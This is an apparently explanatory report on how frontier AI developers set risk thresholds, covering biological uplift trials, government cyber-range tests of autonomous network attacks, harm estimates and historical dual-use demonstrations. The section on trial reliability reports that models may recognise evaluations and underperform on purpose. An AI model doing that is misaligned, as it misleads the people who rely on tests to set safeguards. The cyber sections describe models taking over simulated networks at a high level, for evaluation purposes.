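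The case for precaution is stronger because trials are slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would be without them in the meantime.

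METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on written tests in between. This might leave a model with weak safeguards for a few months, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. A company can't tighten them once it has published the model's weights.

Developers do not apply the precaution consistently. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biological threshold, although OpenAI and Anthropic were already treating their own models as if they had crossed comparable ones. Anthropic has also responded differently to doubt about its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold, and it kept its existing biological safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it had reached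 a judgement about Mythos 5.1 but had been unable to reach one about Opus 4, though Anthropic also decides how much doubt calls for the precaution.

### How far to trust the figures

The developers' trials are very small. The internet-only group in the Mythos Preview trial had six people, so one unusually good or bad participant could noticeably change the comparison. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for its expert trials. They think the rise in uplift from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the weaker result for Opus 4.6 could both be noise.

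Opus 4.6 might also have given less help than it could. Recent models increasingly recognise tests, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model may underperform if it recognises an uplift trial. Testers already use versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, but these versions might still recognise the trial and give poor advice. Because this problem would make models look less capable than they are, it casts more doubt on findings that a model gives little help than on findings that it gives a lot.

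Outsiders can't repeat the developers' trials because they would need the exact task, the marking scheme and a model without safeguards. Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, since the details could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Other scientists have to rely on the company's summary.

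Anthropic is easier to criticise here partly because it has published more. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In July 2025, its *Human uplift trials* listed a reported trial for Anthropic but none for the other six developers it covered, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The Active Site trial shows that an outside group can run a more rigorous test. Its researchers registered the design in advance and published their methods, including the weaknesses. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for a frontier developer, and METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money. The trial still had some ties to the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

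### Whether 2 times is the right mark

Larger and more open trials would give better estimates of uplift, but they could not show that 2 times is the right threshold, because a multiple leaves out the starting success rate. A model that raises novices' success from 1% to 2% has the same uplift as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, but the second would produce far more successful attackers.

A better plan may still not work. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the experts' average score rose from about 34% to 67%, but their plans still averaged 5.8 critical failures. If a single failure is enough to ruin a plan, the chance of success might hardly have changed. But a later model that removed the last few failures might make the plans work while raising the average score only slightly.

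Somebody also has to estimate how uplift in a trial affects the risk of a real outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the original trial's results and one another's estimates, so good shared evidence can narrow this kind of disagreement. But these are forecasts about events with almost no historical record, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical minimum threshold for biology.

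Even a reliable forecast would not settle what limit to set, because a patient waiting for a vaccine that the model could help develop sooner might accept a risk that someone in a country with few hospitals would not.

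## Tests of cyberattack ability and two releases in April 2026

Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They can build a simulated company network, tell a model to take it over and count how often it succeeds, but they can't let volunteers finish making a biological weapon with a model's help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built several of these simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The number of successes still depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how much computing they pay for.

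### A 32-step attack

AISI began testing models' cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning them in chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that real attackers have to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

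AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from AISI, describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the steps. The model starts with access to the network and then works alone.

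A model can score well on separate tasks and still rarely finish a 32-step chain. Suppose it gets through each step 90% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.9³², or about 3%. At 95% per step the chance is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. An improvement that looks small on separate tasks can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. Models can retry failed steps, so the real calculation is more complicated. A model that stalls halfway may also be useful to a skilled attacker who can finish the attack.

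The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company. It has no security staff or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately left a route through. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### From no completions to most attempts

No model released before 2026 completed the range. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16. Two models released in April finished the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 and later in 6 of 10.

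AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 6 came from a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, so it doesn't correct the earlier 3, although Anterola and colleagues use it as the more recent measurement of the same model. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one could therefore cross a threshold without noticing. In the same round of testing, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones 3 times out of 10.

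By the summer, completions were no longer unusual. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished once in 10 attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished, and the best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts.

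The table gives these results with exact 95% intervals, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for small samples.

| Model | Full completions | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
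| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

### What ten attempts can show

The intervals are wide because they are based on only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That probability falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, when *p* is about 31%. A model that scores 0 of 10 could therefore still have a true success rate of almost one in three.

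The comparison between the two April models is unreliable for the same reason. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more completions in about 26% of such comparisons.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard based on this range. A model would need stronger safeguards once the lower end of its range was above zero, and the number of attempts would be fixed in advance. They chose the lower end so that the decision would not depend on "a single noisy draw".

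The rule does not achieve this, because any completion triggers it, even a single lucky run. One success in ten gives a lower end of 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.25%, which is above zero. The lower end is also above zero for one success in a thousand, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a success rate of zero.

"Any completion" might still be a reasonable rule. Anterola and colleagues argue that it is harder to dispute than a threshold such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify, and one full run does prove that the model is capable of completing the test. Their argument for the rule does not depend on their separate estimate of the harm in dollars. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of fifty. A developer that wanted to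 avoid the safeguards would prefer ten, so fixing the number in advance helps only if someone other than the developer chooses it.

A stricter standard of proof would require the lower end of the range to exceed 5%, which takes at least 3 completions in 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 would have failed that standard on its first result and met it on its second.

A precautionary rule would instead require safeguards until testers had shown that the true rate was probably below 5%. They would need 72 attempts without a completion. AISI put the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 72 would cost around $6,100 in model use, plus staff time. A frontier developer could easily afford that. Choosing between these rules means judging whether needless safeguards are worse than missing ones.

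### The missing budget

Success also depends on how long the model may keep working. Testers measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

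AISI's tests of narrower skills provide a smaller example. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens in these tests so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. Whether GPT-5.5 met a threshold based on that sixth task would therefore have depended on the token limit the testers chose.

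The historical results also mix token budgets. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 as completing The Last Ones in 0 of 15 attempts, but according to AISI's April account, only five of its runs continued to 100 million tokens. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. The earlier model GPT-4o never received more than 10 million tokens.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks don't specify a token budget for testing, so two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can automate an attack. Anterola and colleagues propose setting the budget at 100 million tokens and standardizing the software that runs the model during the test.

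Giving every model the same number of tokens would make results comparable, but an attacker's limits are money and time. At the prices AISI recorded, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs of the cheapest model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra runs wouldn't help much if the model always got stuck at the same step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on the range. But a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, though in a real network the failed tries might alert the defenders. A budget based on what a plausible attacker could spend would reflect the danger better than a fixed number of tokens, but testers would have to revise it whenever prices fell.

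### A harder range

Once several models could complete The Last Ones, the test was no longer much use for measuring the strongest models. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

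Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The exact 95% confidence intervals for their success rates start at about 74% and 72%. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

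The success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. A threshold based on this range would have given no early warning, which is a reason to keep using easier tests even after the best models pass them.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold. The results are strong evidence that the models can break into a defended network unaided, but the threshold also refers to real systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulation and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users would encounter.

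Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. It is debatable whether these results cover "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires.

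### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Both models could complete The Last Ones, but the companies treated them very differently under their written policies.

GPT-5.5 reached the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, so it needed safeguards before release. OpenAI released the model publicly without publishing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI note that the public versions of the American closed models in their comparison run with safeguards, which the testers disabled for the comparison.

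Mythos Preview did at least as well on the range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross because the company had dropped that category less than two months earlier.

In practice, Anthropic was the more restrictive of the two. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that secure the most critical software. The research group Epoch AI puts the initiative's size at more than $100 million. A second programme gave vetted security professionals access to advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, divided that programme into three levels of access and said the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic was still trying to reduce how often the filters mistakenly blocked legitimate programming requests.

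It is hard to say whether Mythos Preview needed so much more caution than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. The benchmark results are relevant, but the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence because it reflects GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its abilities. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks, but found it less clear that the model was ahead at discovering flaws. If that is right, two companies looking at the same evidence could reasonably have chosen different release conditions.

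The case suggests that a written threshold does not always make a company more careful. OpenAI's threshold required safeguards but did not limit its model to vetted users, while Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview without having a cyber threshold. But Anthropic chose these limits itself, and no cyber threshold prevented it from releasing the model to everyone.

Restricting access also delays the spread of these abilities for only a limited time. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though much less reliably than the best closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by late July.

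Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold, but the company has kept adding cyber limits elsewhere. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends those limits to new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, comes closest to providing a written scale. Jackson and colleagues found that it sorts AI-enabled cyberattacks into tiers of risk but does not explicitly link those tiers to thresholds.

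## Estimating harm, from a test score to a threshold

A model that takes over a simulated network in six of ten attempts is clearly capable, but the score alone is not enough to estimate how much damage it would do if the public could use it. Someone has to estimate how many people would use it to attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. Someone also has to decide how much damage is too much.

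*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with that last decision. A company would first state a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model enables a certain kind of attack. Its staff trace how a model's abilities could lead to such an attack and estimate the chance at different levels of ability. If the chance passes 1 in 10,000 once a model can find software flaws by itself, that ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check for it directly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this combination of tracing and estimating "risk modeling" and consider it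 the cornerstone of managing AI risk.

The company still decides mainly by capability because estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than tests of capability. Serious incidents are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on possible attackers.

Stating a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which would make the final figure harder to manipulate.

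### From attempts to dollars

Anterola and colleagues tried this kind of estimate for cyberattacks in July 2026. For each kind of attack, they calculated:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtracted the harm that would happen without the model. For example, for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the researchers assumed 50,000 attempts a year. Half would succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a baseline of $100 billion. They assumed public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, an increase of 10%, and that 60% of these would succeed, based on the model's completion rate on the cyber range. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

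Across ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the sabotage of national infrastructure, the baseline totals $500 billion a year and the added harm $67.9 billion. The researchers then multiplied the added harm by a factor for each release condition, with ordinary public access set at 1.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
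| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Staff only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multipliers vary with the attacker. Vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals, but government hackers can pose as legitimate customers, so the researchers gave these hackers the highest multiplier for vetted access.

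They set the limit at $1 billion a year, based on California's definition of catastrophic risk. Expected harm under public access is $67.9 billion a year, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of it to meet the limit. On these figures, vetted access meets the limit, while filtered public access exceeds it by a wide margin.

### How well the figures hold up

The $500 billion baseline is the best-supported input. It comes from a separate study that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined crime surveys with data on security spending, but its 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, safeguards could let through about 7% of the harm expected under public access, and at the high end only 0.7%. The researchers assumed how the total divides among the ten kinds of attack.

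Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their release multipliers are guesses, and the conclusion about vetted access depends on them. They assumed that vetting would prevent 99.1% of the added harm from attacks on large companies. If it prevented only 95%, the total for vetted access would exceed $1 billion. The evidence needed to choose between those numbers, such as how often false identities get through the checks, is scattered across many sources, and some of it may not be public.

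The researchers also assumed that the model gives defenders no benefit. This assumption matters most for phishing, fraud and other common attacks, which account for 73% of the added harm. Defenders are probably best equipped to fight these attacks with AI. When the researchers assumed instead that defensive AI cancels 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from these attacks, the total fell to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Cancelling all of the added harm from these attacks would still leave about $18 billion.

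Under that test, defenders can offset only the harm the model adds. But a model that helps companies repair their software could also reduce crime that already happens. If it cut the existing $500 billion by 14%, the savings would exceed the attackers' gains.

But the calculation also underestimates harm by counting only additional attempts, as if the criminals behind the existing 50,000 ransomware attacks would not use the new model. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, they would do another $20 billion of damage. Making the same adjustment for all six kinds of attack where the researchers expect higher success rates brings the total to about $164 billion.

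Two figures for success against a large company also conflict. The cyber range gives 60%, but multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues call this an open question and use 60%. Using 8.4% instead would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The estimated harm depends little on the test score. By the researchers' figures, even a model that never completed the range would add $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it through phishing, fraud and attacks on smaller businesses. That is about fifty times the $1 billion limit, so a developer that used this limit to set its capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would have to set the capability threshold far below completing the range. Anterola and colleagues instead justify their capability threshold by the jump from no completions to some, and use the dollar estimate to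 show why release conditions matter.

The $1 billion limit is a poor match for this estimate because California's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A model that enabled 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each would reach the limit, but one that created a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion blackout would not, because its expected harm is $0.5 billion. Yet the blackout is much closer to what the law is about. The limit is also very strict for a yearly total, since $1 billion is 0.2% of the estimated harm from cybercrime.

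Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, which exceeds the limit across the whole range of baselines. That conclusion holds under most of these corrections, but it would not hold if defenders benefited greatly.

### The choice of baseline

Anterola and colleagues meant their baseline to be a world without AI, but the $500 billion is an estimate of cybercrime from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which someone with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The baseline therefore probably includes some harm from AI.

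Companies use several other baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from GovAI, lists possible baselines such as human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Some companies also compare their models with competitors' models, and their policies let them weaken safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with less protection.

Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose a company accepts a rise of up to 2 percentage points in the yearly chance of a serious attack, and each new model raises the chance by 1 point over the one before. Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, but the third fails when compared with a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this drift and finds that developers are inconsistent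 about stating which baseline they use. Koessler and colleagues describe an even worse version, in which each company includes the models it expects its rivals to release in its baseline and behaves recklessly because it assumes its rivals will do the same.

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, describes a hypothetical laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten such laboratories existed, the combined chance would be about 9.6% a month, and closing one would lower it to about 8.6%. Each of the ten adds nearly a percentage point, so a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse any of them.

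The excuse works better for misuse by outsiders, who can switch to a rival's model, than for AI systems that might escape a company's control. Each of those systems adds to the total risk, as each laboratory does.

### Chains of stages and the missing biological threshold

As on the 32-step cyber range, the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If four stages have chances of 80%, 50%, 5% and 5%, the overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raised the first stage's chance to 100% would increase the overall chance only to 0.125%. Raising the third stage's chance from 5% to 10% would double the overall chance to 0.2%, even though attackers would still fail at that stage nine times out of ten.

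Anterola and colleagues think biological attacks have this structure. Models already help a lot with planning and other tasks that depend on information, but the physical, hands-on stages remain difficult. A very high score on a written test may therefore correspond to only a small change in danger.

They don't find this entirely reassuring. Attackers may have more than one way past a difficult stage. In the invented example, two independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 9.75% chance of getting past that stage, nearly doubling the overall result. Laboratory automation may also turn some of the physical problems into ones that a model can help with.

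The researchers set no numerical threshold for biology because they had nothing to check the numbers against. Analysts can compare an estimate of cybercrime with records of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to observe how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm they usually do. If one expert put the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people at 1 in 10,000 and another put it at 1 in a million, their expected deaths would be 100 a year and 1 a year, and no existing data could show which was closer.

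The researchers also found no available test to fill the gap that covers the whole chain, that outside groups have validated, and that leading models have not already mastered.

The researchers do sketch a future rule. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. A developer would need stronger safeguards if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled in, say, one scenario out of ten. They would also require the help to come at the hardest stages, so that easy gains don't trigger the rule. That condition seems unnecessary, because help that barely changes the overall chance can't double it.

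### Bayesian networks

A simple chain can't easily represent a factor that affects several stages. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to set cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable affects the ones it points to. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer updates the others.

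Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. A small calculation with partly invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose half of the phishing messages a company receives come from attackers using AI. In research the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The expected click rate is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12%, or 33%. If new evidence raised the share of AI messages to 80%, it would rise to about 46%. The network can also work backward from a click to estimate the message's source. With the original 50% share, a message that someone clicked on has an 82% chance of having come from an AI system.

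A full network would add factors such as the quality of email filters and staff training. Analysts could then change one variable at a time to see which mattered most. Anterola and colleagues say a mature version of their model would need something similar, because criminals use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks but the current version counts password theft and ransomware as separate crimes.

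Most company thresholds are yes-or-no. A network could instead report a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a company could add safeguards well before the chance reached 100%.

So far the researchers have built only small illustrative networks, with no estimate to compare with the $67.9 billion. They found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. If a model succeeds in six in ten attempts on a simulated network, its chance of success against a real company might be 60% or much lower, and the researchers can't use their own networks to settle which without other evidence. Some of the available evidence is also biased, because security firms may exaggerate the threats their products address. Jackson and colleagues write that even with perfect data, deciding what risk is intolerable would remain "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

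### A speed limit for automated AI research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues based their threshold on speed instead of estimating harm. Nobody has seen such automation run its course, and it could make almost every other AI risk worse by leaving less time to prepare. A developer would cross the threshold if AI made progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

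These numbers come from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the normal pace, measured over a year. A year at double speed brings 12 extra months of progress, or (2 − 1) × 12, and three months at five times the speed brings the same amount, or (5 − 1) × 3. But the two are equivalent only over those periods. A company that kept up double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the proposed threshold.

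To measure progress, the researchers use an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the rate of 16.4 for earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but in a little over four months Anthropic had made about seven months more progress than it would have made at the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the earlier rate comes from just two models.

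The warning also comes late, because the index can't show how much a new model speeds up research until that research has produced another model. The proposed threshold doesn't distinguish between causes of faster progress either, so a large purchase of chips could trigger it. The researchers accept this because faster progress might call for more safeguards whatever its cause.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a more direct measure of automation, which is how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the 26% figure is for August and that the share was under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator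 in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

If Claude did 26% of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Making research five times as fast would require Claude to do 80% of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

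Still, the index can miss early signs such as a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. That figure needs outside checking. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude studied how staff had done them and rated how much of the work was automated. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such measures.

### Facts, guesses and choices

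Better evidence could improve many of the inputs to these thresholds, but some of them are decisions about how much harm to tolerate.

| Input | Value used | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime | $500 billion | Estimate based on data, with a tenfold range |
| Success rate against large companies | 60% | Measured in a simulation and assumed for real companies |
| Increase in attempts | 2% to 20% | Guess that data could replace |
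| Release multipliers | 0 to 2 | Guess that audits could replace |
| Benefit to defenders | None | Assumption that data could replace |
| Baseline for comparison | A world without AI | Choice |
| Limit on added cyber harm | $1 billion a year | Choice |
| Limit on the speed of AI progress | Five times the trend for three months | Choice |

The baseline is a choice about how much harm to tolerate, because a company that compares its model with its rivals' models is treating the harm those models do as acceptable. The release multipliers depend on facts, such as how many criminals get past an identity check, even though they look like policy decisions.

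Other industries have not found an obvious place to set such limits. Regulators sometimes look at the risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits, but most seem to copy limits from elsewhere. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chances that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some of the gap reflects differences between the activities, but regulators with much better data than AI developers have still reached very different answers. Koessler and colleagues think governments have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits for AI.

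Regulators may also treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total harm. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills 10. A limit on expected harm alone would require it to be only 100 times less likely, because it kills 100 times as many people.

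## Published demonstrations and how they change minds

A published demonstration is a public report or display showing that an AI model did, or could do, something dangerous. Few people outside the field will read a risk model, but more are likely to hear about a demonstration. One working example proves that something is possible, even if experts had predicted otherwise. It also makes a danger concrete for people who would dismiss a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

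When a demonstration is public, everyone also knows that everyone else has seen it. Suppose ten developers have each found privately that their models can break into hospital networks. Each might accept a shared limit, but none wants to raise the subject and draw attention to its own product. Once one of them publishes, each knows that the other nine know, which game theorists call common knowledge. Any of them can then propose a limit without revealing anything about its own model. This matters because one developer's restraint does little to protect the public if the others don't follow.

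A demonstration shows that the chance of success is above zero, but not how often harm would occur. The formula for expected harm also includes how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, and a demonstration leaves both open. It can't show that a model lacks an ability nobody tested, either. Companies mostly publish what worked, so outsiders seldom learn which tasks a model failed at.

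### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Scientists had disagreed about whether it could spread this way among mammals. The experiments showed that it could in ferrets, but they did not show how the viruses would behave in people or how likely anyone was to misuse the method.

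The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference that September, so the board could hope to keep only the method secret. In January, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization preferred full publication after a delay.

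The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made clearer that Fouchier's airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts suggested. Members had also heard more about how the findings could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in birds. Officials had found no workable way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

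Some of this was a matter of measurement, since the researchers could clarify how deadly the virus was to ferrets. But the members split 12 to 6 after reading the same paper and attending the same meeting, so more data might not have united them. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had set up the meeting in a way that favoured publication.

The dispute affected government policy as well as the two papers. That same week, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review the research they fund on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins for this kind of risk. It had consulted the board about the flu experiments only after scientists had created the viruses and submitted the manuscripts to the journals.

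### Toxic molecules on a computer

Ten years later, a small American drug-discovery company ran a similar experiment without making anything. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes how they set a program that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. They were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known nerve agents that were not in its training data.

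The known agents are a partial check, because they show that the program could arrive at molecules that really are dangerous. Nobody made or tested the new ones, so the figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions. A chemist would still have to find out which molecules were as toxic as predicted, and whether and how they could be made. The report did not show that these steps had become any easier, but it made the danger easy to imagine. It drew wide press coverage and became a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons, though there is little sign that it led directly to new rules.

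### Mythos Preview and the change in Washington

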